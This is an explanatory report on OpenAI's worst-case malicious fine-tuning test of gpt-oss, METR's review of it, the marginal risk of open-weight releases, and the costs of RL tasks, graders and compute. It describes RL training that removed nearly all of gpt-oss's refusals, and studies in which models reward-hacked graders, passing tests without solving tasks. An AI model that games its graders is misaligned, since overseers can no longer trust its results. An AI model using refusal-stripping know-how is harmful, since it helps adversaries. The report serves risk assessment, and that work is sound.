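Whether 367 attempts would expose an attacker depends on where they take place. Someone searching a copy of publicly available code for weaknesses can fail hundreds of times without anybody noticing, and Wallace and colleagues think this may be feasible for a well-resourced group. Hundreds of failed attempts on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

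### Why the contest training changed so little

Training gpt-oss to comply and letting it browse both improved its results in biology, but neither helped much in cybersecurity. The released model never refused the cybersecurity tests, so training it to comply could not raise its scores. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and it found something that helped it make progress in only 4%.

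Most of the failures the team examined had little to do with hacking. The model waited on commands that took too long, misunderstood its tools' time limits, misread their output, dropped promising approaches, and sometimes gave up and guessed. It also made poor use of the hints in the simulated networks. These are weaknesses in general agentic skill, the ability to work through a long task with tools. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in that skill, so the team was not surprised that a few hundred extra exercises in one subject did not make much difference.

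The diagnosis is plausible, but reading the failures shows only what went wrong, not why training failed to correct it. RL is in principle well suited to correcting habits such as giving up too early. The training set may have been too small. Comparing runs with 50, 264 and several thousand challenges would help distinguish a shortage of tasks from a limit in the model, but Wallace and colleagues report results for only one set.

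If gpt-oss was held back in the hacking tests by weakness at managing time, using tools and persisting with long tasks, the result offers only limited reassurance. Developers want to improve those skills because they are useful in almost any office job, and doing so would remove what held gpt-oss back, even if no one rewarded the model for hacking.

OpenAI tried other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores, including supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a precursor of o3 and having the model propose several next actions at every step and choose among them. None added more than four percentage points. The failure of the fine-tuning is mildly surprising, since Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, imitating a stronger model extended what a weaker one could solve. The examples came only from training-set challenges that the o3 precursor had solved, which may have been too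 few or too easy to carry over to professional ones.

### Reasons to think the estimate is too low

A worst-case test has to be as good as the best attack somebody might attempt, and Wallace and colleagues list several ways theirs could fall short. Their training sets were small and uneven, with many cryptography challenges, for example, but none based on previously unknown flaws in real software. Collecting better material requires specialists, and an adversary who hired them might get further than OpenAI did.

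The software around the model was also simple. It provided a browser or a terminal but no system for dividing a long task among several copies of the model or tracking progress. Other researchers have shown that such systems improve performance. They would address some of the weaknesses the team found, such as losing track of time, and an adversary could build them without training the model.

RL may also have been the wrong method for part of the test, because many harmful abilities depend on combining facts about the world. The team acknowledges that training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might add more than RL did. However, gpt-oss scored about as well in biology as a comparable model pretrained on twice as much biology text.

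The tests could overstate or understate how useful a model would be in practice. Most are proxy benchmarks that measure skills such as spotting a mistake in a written procedure, so a model could do well on all four biology tests and still be of little use to a novice carrying out a procedure in a laboratory. gpt-oss also works only with text, which limits its help when someone needs advice about what they can see. However, a benchmark covers only the obstacles its makers thought of, and a model might help with others.

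Some of the tests are also short enough for chance to affect the scores. The comparison with experts on TroubleshootingBench uses 52 questions. If those are a sample of the questions one could ask, a score near 36% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so a score just below the expert mark does not show that the model is worse than the experts.

Most of these points suggest that a determined adversary could do somewhat better than the study found, but not how much better. OpenAI's use of its own training system suggests that an adversary might do worse, though a gap in the training data would remain whatever system was used.

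### Rivals that did not get the same training

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss depended partly on how it compared with other open-weight models of mid-2025. If one of them was already as capable in biology, an adversary would gain little from the new release. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four models in biology, but mostly by small margins. It matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, was slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA, and was indistinguishable from the other three on the long-form questions. Its only statistically significant lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss also led before the fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without substantially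 advancing what open-weight models could do.

The comparison was uneven because the team did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools in its internal tests. As the team noted, this probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that its marginal risk was small. But the team did not measure how dangerous the rivals could become if they were retrained too. The study therefore more easily supports the claim that gpt-oss is about as capable as models already available than the claim that it is safe.

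The fairest comparison is between the released gpt-oss without browsing and the other released models. On most tests, another open-weight model performed at or near the level of gpt-oss. This comparison has a different limitation, because it tests the models before retraining. It is weak evidence of how they would compare afterward unless they would all gain about equally, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some may be easier to fine-tune than others.

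Marginal risk also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during OpenAI's evaluation, which made gpt-oss look less exceptional. A developer can therefore report a smaller marginal risk by waiting for a competitor to release first. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, none of them a clear step beyond the last, could bring open-weight models to the High level. They recommend considering absolute risk as well.

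At the end of the August 2025 abstract, Wallace and colleagues noted that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they write instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm from release is "limited". Their evidence for this claim about harm still consists of test scores.

### What METR reviewed

Three outside parties commented on the method before the release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

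METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight, apparently because it considered one only partly adopted. In response to the review, OpenAI corrected its version of ProtocolQA, which had overestimated performance, and ran all the models on it again. It also added exercises on faulty laboratory procedures to the training and published results that separate refusals from lack of ability.

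OpenAI required the review's recommendations to concern the training or the tests and to be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. This left little room to request a much larger collection of training tasks, which might have been the most useful addition. The early draft that METR read had preliminary results for another model, o4-mini. METR did not assess the overall abilities of gpt-oss or the merits of releasing it, so its review is not an endorsement of OpenAI's conclusion.

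METR's main complaint was about the High threshold. OpenAI has not published which scores, or which expert results, would put a model in that category. When METR raised this again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR had also noticed that o3 already scored above the expert mark on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. That one test might therefore have decided whether a model counted as High, but outsiders could not tell. One recommendation was to leave ProtocolQA out of the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information.

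OpenAI's statement that gpt-oss remained below High depends on a threshold that only OpenAI can see. The comparison with o3 does not solve this problem, because OpenAI also placed o3 below that threshold. METR describes o3 as close to it. An independent reader can check that gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on particular tests, but not how far below the threshold it was.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. In the passage about thresholds, it removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the paper and the published version.

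The review did not cover actors with more resources than OpenAI's assumed adversary. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model on a large scale, with no harmful intent, and then publishes the new weights. A later adversary would benefit from the start-up's specialists, data and computing without paying for them, so a limit on the adversary's own budget does not cover this case.

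### Tests on later models

The scores are for models from mid-2025, and both gpt-oss and the models OpenAI compared it with have since had stronger successors. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. The finding that extra training added little in cybersecurity is especially likely to become outdated, because it depended on general weaknesses that developers were working to remove.

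No developer appears to have published a comparable test of an open-weight language model released in 2026. The nearest later work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025), describes an adversarial test of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA instead of human language. Evo 2's developers had removed data on viruses that infect humans before pretraining. Fine-tuning on related viruses restored the ability to model the missing ones in less than an hour on a single H100. The test did not use RL, and it measured how well the model predicts genetic sequences and their effects, not how much it could help someone cause harm. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that worst-case training must take a lot of compute. The amount needed depends on what is missing and how closely the available data resembles it.

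Meta took another approach with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that it released in August 2026. In the model card, which is copied in Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, Meta compared it with other open-weight models on biology and chemistry tests. Meta found it about equal to others of its size and weaker than larger ones, and concluded that it was unlikely to enable new threats. Meta inferred that the cybersecurity risk was moderate or lower because its stronger model, Muse Spark 1.0, had received that rating. The card describes no malicious fine-tuning. Meta had left such training out for an earlier release, Code World Model, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, whereas OpenAI had assumed almost the opposite.

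Comparing a small model with other released models is reasonable when better ones are freely available, because an adversary would start with the best one. This argument doesn't apply to the strongest open-weight model available, and it relies on someone having tested that model properly.

Meta's next release came closer to that position. On 15 October 2026 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta calls the most capable open-weight model from an American company. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), the model had extra safety training because others can modify it, and it passed release criteria derived from Meta's own risk framework. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that it derives from Muse Spark 1.2. In July, Meta could not rule out that the previous version, Muse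 Spark 1.1, posed a high risk in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity before safeguards were applied.

Neither Mint nor Arab 48 mentions a test in which Meta retrained the open model as an adversary would, though Meta may have run one without publicizing it. Such a test matters more for Meta's model than it did for gpt-oss, because Meta could not rule out that its model would be high risk without safeguards, and a short stage of RL ended nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals.

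## What the computing costs

The RL runs that researchers and companies documented in 2026 cost from about a hundred dollars to, on a rough estimate, tens of millions. The seven-figure computing budget of OpenAI's hypothetical adversary falls within this range. The cost depends mainly on the number and length of the rollouts and the size of the model.

### Generating, scoring and updating

Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) ran several RL experiments for the research firm SemiAnalysis and reported them in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*. They use "generator" for the part of the system that produces rollouts and "trainer" for the part that updates the weights.

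Scoring can take almost no time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes the training of two Cantonese-language models, with 8 and 30 billion weights. In the first stage of RL, scoring took about eleven seconds in total over 150 steps. Scoring takes longer when the grader is another language model, or when every rollout needs its own simulated computer.

Generation usually takes most of the training time. Its share was 50–76% in *TAILROLL* (2026), 60–80% in *BatchGen* (2026) and over 70% in *ROSE* (2026), which trained agents that use tools. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory again. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on speed. The trainer can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together, because they already exist, so it does much more computation each time it reads the weights.

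Rollouts of unequal length make the waste worse. If 15 rollouts in a group of 16 finish within a minute and the last one takes ten, the chips have only one rollout to work on for nine minutes. *TAILROLL* reports that the generating hardware was idle for 17–57% of the rollout time. In a test with DeepSeek-R1 on 16 chips, *BatchGen* found that the last eight or fewer rollouts accounted for 30–80% of the rollout time.

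The share of time spent generating rollouts varies with the task. In the first RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took 23% of the time for the larger model, and updating the weights took 41%. In the second stage, a few rollouts reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, and generation took 87%.

Many large systems let the trainer work on earlier rollouts while the generator produces new ones. This saves time, but the model learns from attempts by a slightly outdated version of itself, and learning suffers if that version is too old. Even with this arrangement, the trainer in the SemiAnalysis experiments spent 30% to 74% of its time waiting. In one run, the generator had three times as many chips as the trainer, and the system still threw away 60% of the rollouts it started because they had failed or were unfinished when enough others were ready.

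### Estimating a run

Since generation usually dominates, a rough estimate can start from the number of tokens:

$$\text{cost} = \text{tasks} \times \text{passes} \times \text{rollouts per task} \times \text{tokens per rollout} \times \text{price per token}$$

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 harmless tasks, such as finding the mistake in a small accounting program. With five passes through the whole set, 16 rollouts per task in each pass and 50,000 tokens per rollout, the model writes 4 billion tokens. That costs $4,000 at $1 per million tokens and $60,000 at $15 per million.

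Prices can vary sixfold between versions of the same model. Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, sells two versions of its model Composer 2.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, they are equally intelligent, but a million tokens of output cost $2.50 from the slower version and $15 from the faster one. Sellers' prices also include a profit, which someone running the model on their own machines doesn't pay.

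Because the formula only multiplies, a tenfold change in any factor changes the cost tenfold:

| Illustrative run | Tokens | Cost at $1 per million | Cost at $15 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example, but with 5,000 tokens per rollout | 400 million | $400 | $6,000 |
| The example | 4 billion | $4,000 | $60,000 |
| The example, but with 500,000 tokens per rollout | 40 billion | $40,000 | $600,000 |
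| As many rollouts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero (5.3 million), at 10,000 tokens each | 53 billion | $53,000 | $800,000 |

The third row is not far-fetched, since Cursor writes that its training rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The formula counts only the tokens the model writes. An agent also reads files, web pages and tool output, which adds to the bill, though sellers usually charge less for input. Updating the weights also costs money. If generation takes 70% of the hardware's time, everything else adds about 43% to the cost of generation.

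Small runs can be very cheap. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) puts the cost of training agents at $76 for a benchmark of website tasks and $108 for one of simulated household tasks. The second RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,697 chip-hours across both models, or about $3,400 at an illustrative $2 an hour. It used five times as much computing as all the pretraining and non-RL fine-tuning the project did on its starting models.

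### Costs outside the formula

Failed attempts added 775 chip-hours to the *CantoneseLLM v2* total, an increase of 46%. Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis lost many runs to faults in the simulated computers, usually late in the run, after they had spent most of the money.

A run can also finish without improving the model much. In an experiment with the open-weight model GLM-5, SemiAnalysis chose tasks that were too easy. On average, the model succeeded in every attempt at 55% of the problems, so those problems gave no training signal, and the average score stayed flat. After a run like this, the developer has to change the tasks or settings and pay for another run.

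Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much whole companies spend on such trial and error. Final runs accounted for about 10% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax, so the total was roughly four to ten times the cost of the final runs. An adversary who copied a published method should need less experimentation than these companies, which were developing new ones. Denain and Wu looked for such a saving among companies behind the frontier, but with only three companies the evidence was inconclusive.

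Engineers are another expense, partly because faults in RL software can spoil a run without stopping it. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes a fault that silently corrupted the model's rollouts because the generator kept using some outdated numbers after each update. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (Jiang, 2026), a conference talk, describes others that made the trainer adjust the wrong parts of the model. Engineers who can find such faults may well cost more than the tokens in the example.

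A price per token hides the cost of idle hardware. A company that sells tokens can keep its chips busy with requests from many customers. But someone who rents a cluster pays for every hour, including the time when chips sit idle until the last few rollouts finish.

### Model size and LoRA

The largest open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. One such model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion weights but uses about 32 billion of them for each token. It therefore requires about as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller model, but the machines still need enough memory to hold all the weights.

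Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because for each weight the trainer also stores a more precise copy and running averages of recent adjustments to it. Feng and Bertoncini report that one saved copy of the full training state of Kimi K3, a newer model with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up about 28 terabytes, or ten bytes per weight.

Jiang calculates that training all the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking requires at least 288 A100s, an older type of Nvidia data-centre chip, even with rollouts limited to about 4,000 tokens. At the rental price used in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), $1.50 an hour for each A100, 288 of them would cost about $10,000 a day. Many organisations could afford that, but it is harder to get 288 chips connected by a fast network and software that keeps them working together.

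LoRA needs less memory because the trainer keeps its extra numbers only for the small set of added weights. For Kimi K2, Jiang puts that set at 32 billion weights, about 3% of the model. BestHub's *How Mind Lab Trained a Trillion‑Parameter Agentic Memory* reports that the company Mind Lab trained Kimi K2 with LoRA on 64 H800s, a newer type of chip. That is less than a quarter of the number in Jiang's calculation. Both figures need some caution because Jiang works for Mind Lab, which sells training as a service, and BestHub's article is a second-hand account.

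LoRA saves less of the total cost than one might expect from the 3% figure. It doesn't reduce the number of tokens, and every rollout still passes through the full model. If generation is 70% of the cost, the total would fall by only 30% even if LoRA made everything else free. Its larger effect is to shrink the smallest cluster that can do the job, which allows more people to attempt it.

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, which announces software for running and training the model, gives a more detailed example. A LoRA run on Kimi K3 used 64 GB300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, for 12 hours. At an illustrative five dollars per chip-hour, the run would cost about $3,800.

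The token formula gives a much lower figure for the same run. The model made 64 rollouts in each of 60 steps, with at most 4,096 tokens per rollout, or fewer than 16 million tokens in total. Even at $15 per million, they would cost about $240, a sixteenth of the hardware estimate. With only one rollout per chip at each step, the hardware ran well below capacity. The run was a demonstration of new software, and a longer one would probably use the chips better, but the gap shows that the formula can badly underestimate the cost of a small run on a very large model.

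A larger model may also need fewer steps. Feng and Bertoncini work for Applied Compute, another company that sells training. They write that 50 steps of training all of Kimi K3's weights, completed within a day, matched the result that a model of about 300 billion weights had reached over several days. They don't name the task, the score or the price, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

### Ten more mathematics problems

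During the LMSYS run, Kimi K3's score on AIME 2024 rose from 43.3% to 76.7%, or from 13 of 30 problems to 23. That is a large improvement for a few thousand dollars and is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show whether the model learned any new mathematics.

The test had the same 4,096-token limit as the training, and a correct solution that ran past the limit counted as wrong. RL therefore rewarded the model for finishing sooner. Yang found that most of the gain from RL under tight limits came from finishing in time. Kimi K3 may likewise have already been able to solve some or all of its ten extra problems in a longer answer. Testing the original model on the same 30 problems with a higher token limit would show whether it could, but LMSYS reports no such test.

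The small size of the run also suggests that training changed the model's habits. If the grader marked each answer only as right or wrong, 3,840 rollouts supplied at most 3,840 bits of information, less than 500 bytes. That could be enough to teach a model to be brief, but not to teach it much new mathematics.

An adversary with the original model could get much the same benefit by allowing longer answers and paying for the extra tokens each time.

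### Cursor's training on someone else's weights

Cursor is the best-documented example of a company running RL on another developer's weights at a much larger scale. Its model Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, a later member of the Kimi K2 family. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then ran RL on programming tasks. It used each task only once, so the number of passes in the formula was one and the number of tasks had to be large.

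The tasks ran in copies of the programming environment that Cursor sells, with the same tools. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and Cursor's platform can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines in a single cluster. The training run used graphics processors in three regions. Cursor had already built much of this infrastructure for its ordinary business, but an adversary would be unlikely to have anything comparable.

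| Test, as run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, taken from Cursor engineers' own work | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench, varied tasks at a command line | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, repairs to public software | 65.1% | 73.7% |

The improvement was largest on Cursor's own benchmark, which most resembles the training tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual it may be close to zero, because Moonshot reported a score of 73.0% for Kimi K2.5. The scores also combine the effects of RL and continued pretraining. In a smaller experiment on another model, Cursor found that more continued pretraining led to higher rewards in a later RL run of fixed length. Some of Composer 2's apparent skill may therefore depend on knowledge it gained before RL.

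Cursor also found that RL raised both the average score and the best score across several attempts at each task. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. The evidence is useful because the model is far larger than most in the dispute about new abilities, and the tasks are long and involve tools. But the best of a few attempts would also improve if the model only became more reliable at solving problems it could already solve. Cursor does not compare the models over hundreds of attempts per task, as Yue and colleagues did, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

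### Compared with pretraining

The technical report gives no cost for the run. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, as writing that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, which started from the same weights, Cursor claims its own training made up 85% of the total computing.

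An estimate of what Kimi K2 cost to pretrain can turn these shares into money. A standard rule puts the arithmetic needed for pretraining at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights that each token uses, and *D* the number of training tokens. According to InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025), Kimi K2 uses 32 billion weights per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That makes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

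To convert operations into dollars, Denain and Wu assume that pretraining uses 15–35% of an H800's maximum speed and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, pretraining Kimi K2 once cost about $4 million to $17 million, excluding experiments, staff and data. Kimi K2.5 presumably cost more.

If Cursor did three times that much computing for Composer 2, its share would cost $11 million to $50 million at the same efficiency. RL usually uses chips less efficiently, which would raise the cost. Denain and Wu assume chips run at 5–20% of maximum speed in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, which shows how uncertain this number is. Cursor also used newer chips and faster, less precise arithmetic, which would lower the cost. Tens of millions of dollars is a reasonable guess, but the estimate is too uncertain to be more precise.

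Released weights are worth much more to some users than to others. They supplied only 15–25% of the computing behind Cursor's Composer models, though Cursor also avoided preparing trillions of tokens of text. For someone who spends $60,000 on RL, they supply at least 98% of the computing. Cursor has since begun training a model from scratch with SpaceX, which bought the company. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that the new model uses 10 to 20 times as much computing as Cursor's earlier ones.

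The advantage of starting from released weights is smaller for small models, because they are cheap to pretrain. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* puts the cost of pretraining a model with 4 billion weights at about $26,000, which is within the cost range of the RL example.

### Hosted services and private machines

Cursor relied on Fireworks AI for part of this computing. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Moonshot that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' hosted platform under a commercial partnership. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* adds that Fireworks generated the rollouts, while Cursor ran the trainer and the programming environments.

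Other services take over more of the work. Jiang writes that customers of Mind Lab's service, MinT, choose the data, the method and the tests, while the company runs the hardware and recovers from failures. Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis judge Tinker, the hosted service of Thinking Machines, more cost-efficient than running one's own RL system. One likely reason is that fewer chips sit idle when many customers share them.

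A host can identify its customers and inspect their tasks, graders and rollouts. It can also refuse a customer or stop a run partway through. Hosted training therefore restores some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights, though how much depends on whether hosts carry out these checks. Jiang's talk and the post by Feng and Bertoncini both focus on engineering and describe no checks on customers or their data.

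Someone who rents bare machines from a cloud company exposes less. The company knows who pays and how many chips they use, but it doesn't need to see the training tasks. Someone who owns the hardware exposes none of this to an outside company. An adversary who wants that privacy gives up the shared chips and the specialists who keep the software working. This loss matters little for a small model, which may need only one machine, but training a model like Kimi K3 means finding dozens of the newest chips, even with LoRA.

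Screening would work best against openly dangerous training tasks. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss on hacking, the model failed mostly because it managed time and tools badly. A customer could train it to manage both better using ordinary office or programming tasks, which a host that looked only for harmful content would have no reason to refuse.

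## What tasks, graders and expert data cost

The earlier estimate of $4,000 to $60,000 for training a model to find mistakes in accounting programs covered only the tokens the model wrote. The 1,000 training tasks, each with a grader, would cost another $200,000 to $2 million at the prices AI companies pay outside suppliers.

The prices come from a post in Epoch AI's newsletter by Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at firms that sell RL environments. They give 2026 spending as a projection, so the post probably describes the market around the start of that year.

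People in this market use the words "environment" and "task" loosely. In a typical case, the environment is a working copy of a spreadsheet program. One task might be to summarise a company's revenue by region, with a grader that compares the result with a correct one. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. A programming environment often has just one task, because setting up another copy of the code costs little.

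| What the buyer gets | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 |
| One exceptionally complex software task | Up to about $20,000, but rarely |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, an office messaging program | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive use of an environment or task | Four to five times the ordinary price |

Several interviewees agreed on the price range for a task, but only one gave the figure for a product like Slack. The website price comes from SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), which also reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. Reusing a copy greatly reduces its cost per task. Spread over 300 tasks, a $300,000 copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each, and a $20,000 copy adds $67.

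### What the money pays for

Part of the cost comes from making tasks realistic. A copy of a website has to respond as the real one would, or the model learns habits that fail outside training. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies on offer are too buggy to be useful. For specialised work, sellers also hire professionals, such as accountants or doctors, to describe the job, write expected solutions and decide what should earn a high score. Interviewees said finding these experts was easier than managing them and checking that they had done the work themselves instead of asking a language model.

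The grader is harder to get right, because it has to withstand reward hacking. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks, without showing them the graders' code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models try to write code changes for 49 public programming tasks that passed the tests but behaved differently from the real repair. An older model succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and a newer one on 57.8%, so a grader that is good enough for today's model may be too weak for the next one. Not every such change was a serious error, because some of the differences were in cases the task never mentioned.

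Getting the difficulty right is the other main expense, since a model learns nothing through RL from a task it always passes or always fails. Buyers told Barber and Denain that they wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and that they might drop a task once the model passed it about 70% of the time. To measure the pass rate, the seller has to run a model on the task many times, and the rate varies by model.

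Tasks can quickly become less useful as a model trains on them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, could reliably solve about 10% of its competitive programming problems when RL began and about 70% by the end. Reflection also continued to remove tasks when it saw the model cheat on them. It had collected several million tasks from public sources, sellers and its own software, and kept nearly one million of them.

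Repairing old tasks takes skilled work too. Rajan reports that the maintainers of one programming benchmark spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or withdrawing 480 of its 731 tasks. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that is about $40,000, or $84 for each of the 480 tasks. Rajan then tested a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and found that a model could still pass the tests for 23 of them without solving the task.

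### Mechanize's case against cheap tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (August 2025) that AI companies should pay much more for each task. They wrote for Mechanize, which sells RL environments and so has an interest in the conclusion.

Their argument starts from how much a company spends on computing for each task. They expected a typical rollout to grow from 100,000 to 500,000 tokens within a year. With 64 rollouts per task and a price of $15 per million tokens, one training run would use $480 of computing on a single task. Five runs would bring the total to $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on a task makes little sense if its flaws waste $2,400 of computing. They concluded that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, compared with a sensible minimum of about $500 at the time.

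The $2,400 is therefore a forecast for about August 2026, although Barber and Denain repeat it as an estimate of what companies already spend. It also depends heavily on the assumed token price and number of rollouts. Mechanize used the retail price of a leading closed model, and at $1 per million tokens the total would be $160. Mechanize also attributed the group of 64 rollouts to DeepSeek-R1, whereas Guo and colleagues report groups of 16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Using 16 rollouts would alone reduce the total to $600.

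Reflection's training run for Beam provides a rough check. It used 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks, or about 7.1 million chip-hours. At the illustrative $5 an hour used earlier for this type of chip, the run cost about $35 million. Reflection used nearly a million tasks, so it spent about $35 per task, or $175 if it reuses every task in five similar runs. Beam is not one of the flagship models Mechanize had in mind, and the largest companies may spend far more per task. But Reflection calls this one of the largest RL runs by any developer of open models, and its spending per task was much closer to $35 than to $2,400.

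Mechanize's principle that spending on tasks and computing should rise together may still be right, but for a small run it implies using cheap tasks. In the accounting example, computing costs only $4 to $60 per task, so a $1,000 task would have to be much better than a cheap one to be worth buying. Someone with a budget that small would usually do better to look for free tasks or have a model write them.

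### Free tasks and tasks written by models

The public supply of tasks is largest in programming. Developers of free software publish their code with a history of every repair, and often with tests that show whether the repair worked. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated project that turned 450,000 proposed changes to public code into 21,336 usable tasks. Prime Intellect, a company, runs a public hub where people share environments. For Beam, Reflection drew on seven public collections of software tasks, but it judged the public command-line tasks it looked at too poor to use.

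Much less is available to download outside programming. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained agents to use web browsers and other software, and had to generate its own tasks because so few were available. Researchers also don't always release the tasks behind their published work. *Tmax* (2026) names two projects on command-line agents that did not release their RL environments.

Shared benchmarks are another free source of tasks that already come with graders. But anyone who trains on a benchmark can no longer use it to measure progress, and Rajan and others found in their audits that the graders are often easy to fool.

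Language models can also write new tasks. The prices in 2026 studies range from cents to tens of dollars, mostly because the studies disagree about what counts as a finished task:

| Study | Cost per task | What a task had to pass |
|---|---|---|
| *Terminal-World* | About $0.10 | The environment had to build and run |
| *EnactToM* | $9.70 | Several checks, including one on difficulty |
| *AutoDataBench* | $4.81–$27.69 | Checks for originality, a sound grader and the right difficulty for one particular model |

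*Terminal-World* (2026) produced 5,723 command-line environments for a total of $999.59 in fees, including an example solution attempt for each. *EnactToM* (2026) generated test tasks about reasoning over what others know. Each draft cost $0.74, but the project made about 13 attempts for every task it kept. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), about half of the generated environments passed checking.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, came closest to the standard a buyer would apply. They gave five leading models an existing task, along with records of another model's attempts at it, and asked for a new task of the same kind. A new task was usable only if the other model solved it in one to four of six attempts. Between 75% and 85% of the tasks failed this test. When one of the five models had four times as long, it produced about three times as many usable tasks, but each still cost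 about $12.

Copies of software are getting easier to make as well. For *Fara-1.5* (2026), a coding agent built six working imitations of services such as email and a calendar. People reviewed each one several times and told the agent what was missing. The project suggests that the $300,000 figure may come down, though it doesn't show what a faithful copy of a product like Slack would now cost.

### Whether generated tasks train as well

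Cheap tasks don't save money if the model learns less from them. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) varied only the source of the RL tasks, and average accuracy changed by up to 7.6 percentage points. Repeating the same run changed it by about two points, so the choice of tasks clearly mattered.

Generated tasks did better in the most direct comparison with human-written ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on 20,000 generated problems of four types. It did better than a model trained on 25,000 real programming contest questions, both on tests outside programming and when given ten attempts at each programming problem. The advantage may have come from the variety of the problems rather than from who wrote them. The contest questions were also written to challenge human programmers, so they are not a substitute for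 tasks that an expert designs to train a model.

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), by contrast, trained agents in a simulated company with expert-written marking schemes and tasks modelled on real office work, and it credits these features for skills that carried over to other settings. It also warns that generated tasks can have artificial patterns that limit what a model learns. To settle whether expert tasks train models better, someone would have to train two copies of a model with equal computing power, one on commissioned expert tasks and one on generated tasks. No 2026 study appears to have done this.

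Reflection found that tasks from sellers were difficult and high-quality but expensive, and decided that its own task-generating software could supply enough good ones for Beam. That software relied on engineers who could inspect failures and revise it many times. Someone who used the same method without such engineers would probably get worse tasks.

### Which kinds of success can be checked

The cost of a grader depends largely on how anyone can know that an attempt succeeded.

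| Kind of task | Usual check | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a short answer | A program compares the answer with a key | It rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Programming | A program runs tests | The tests miss some mistakes |
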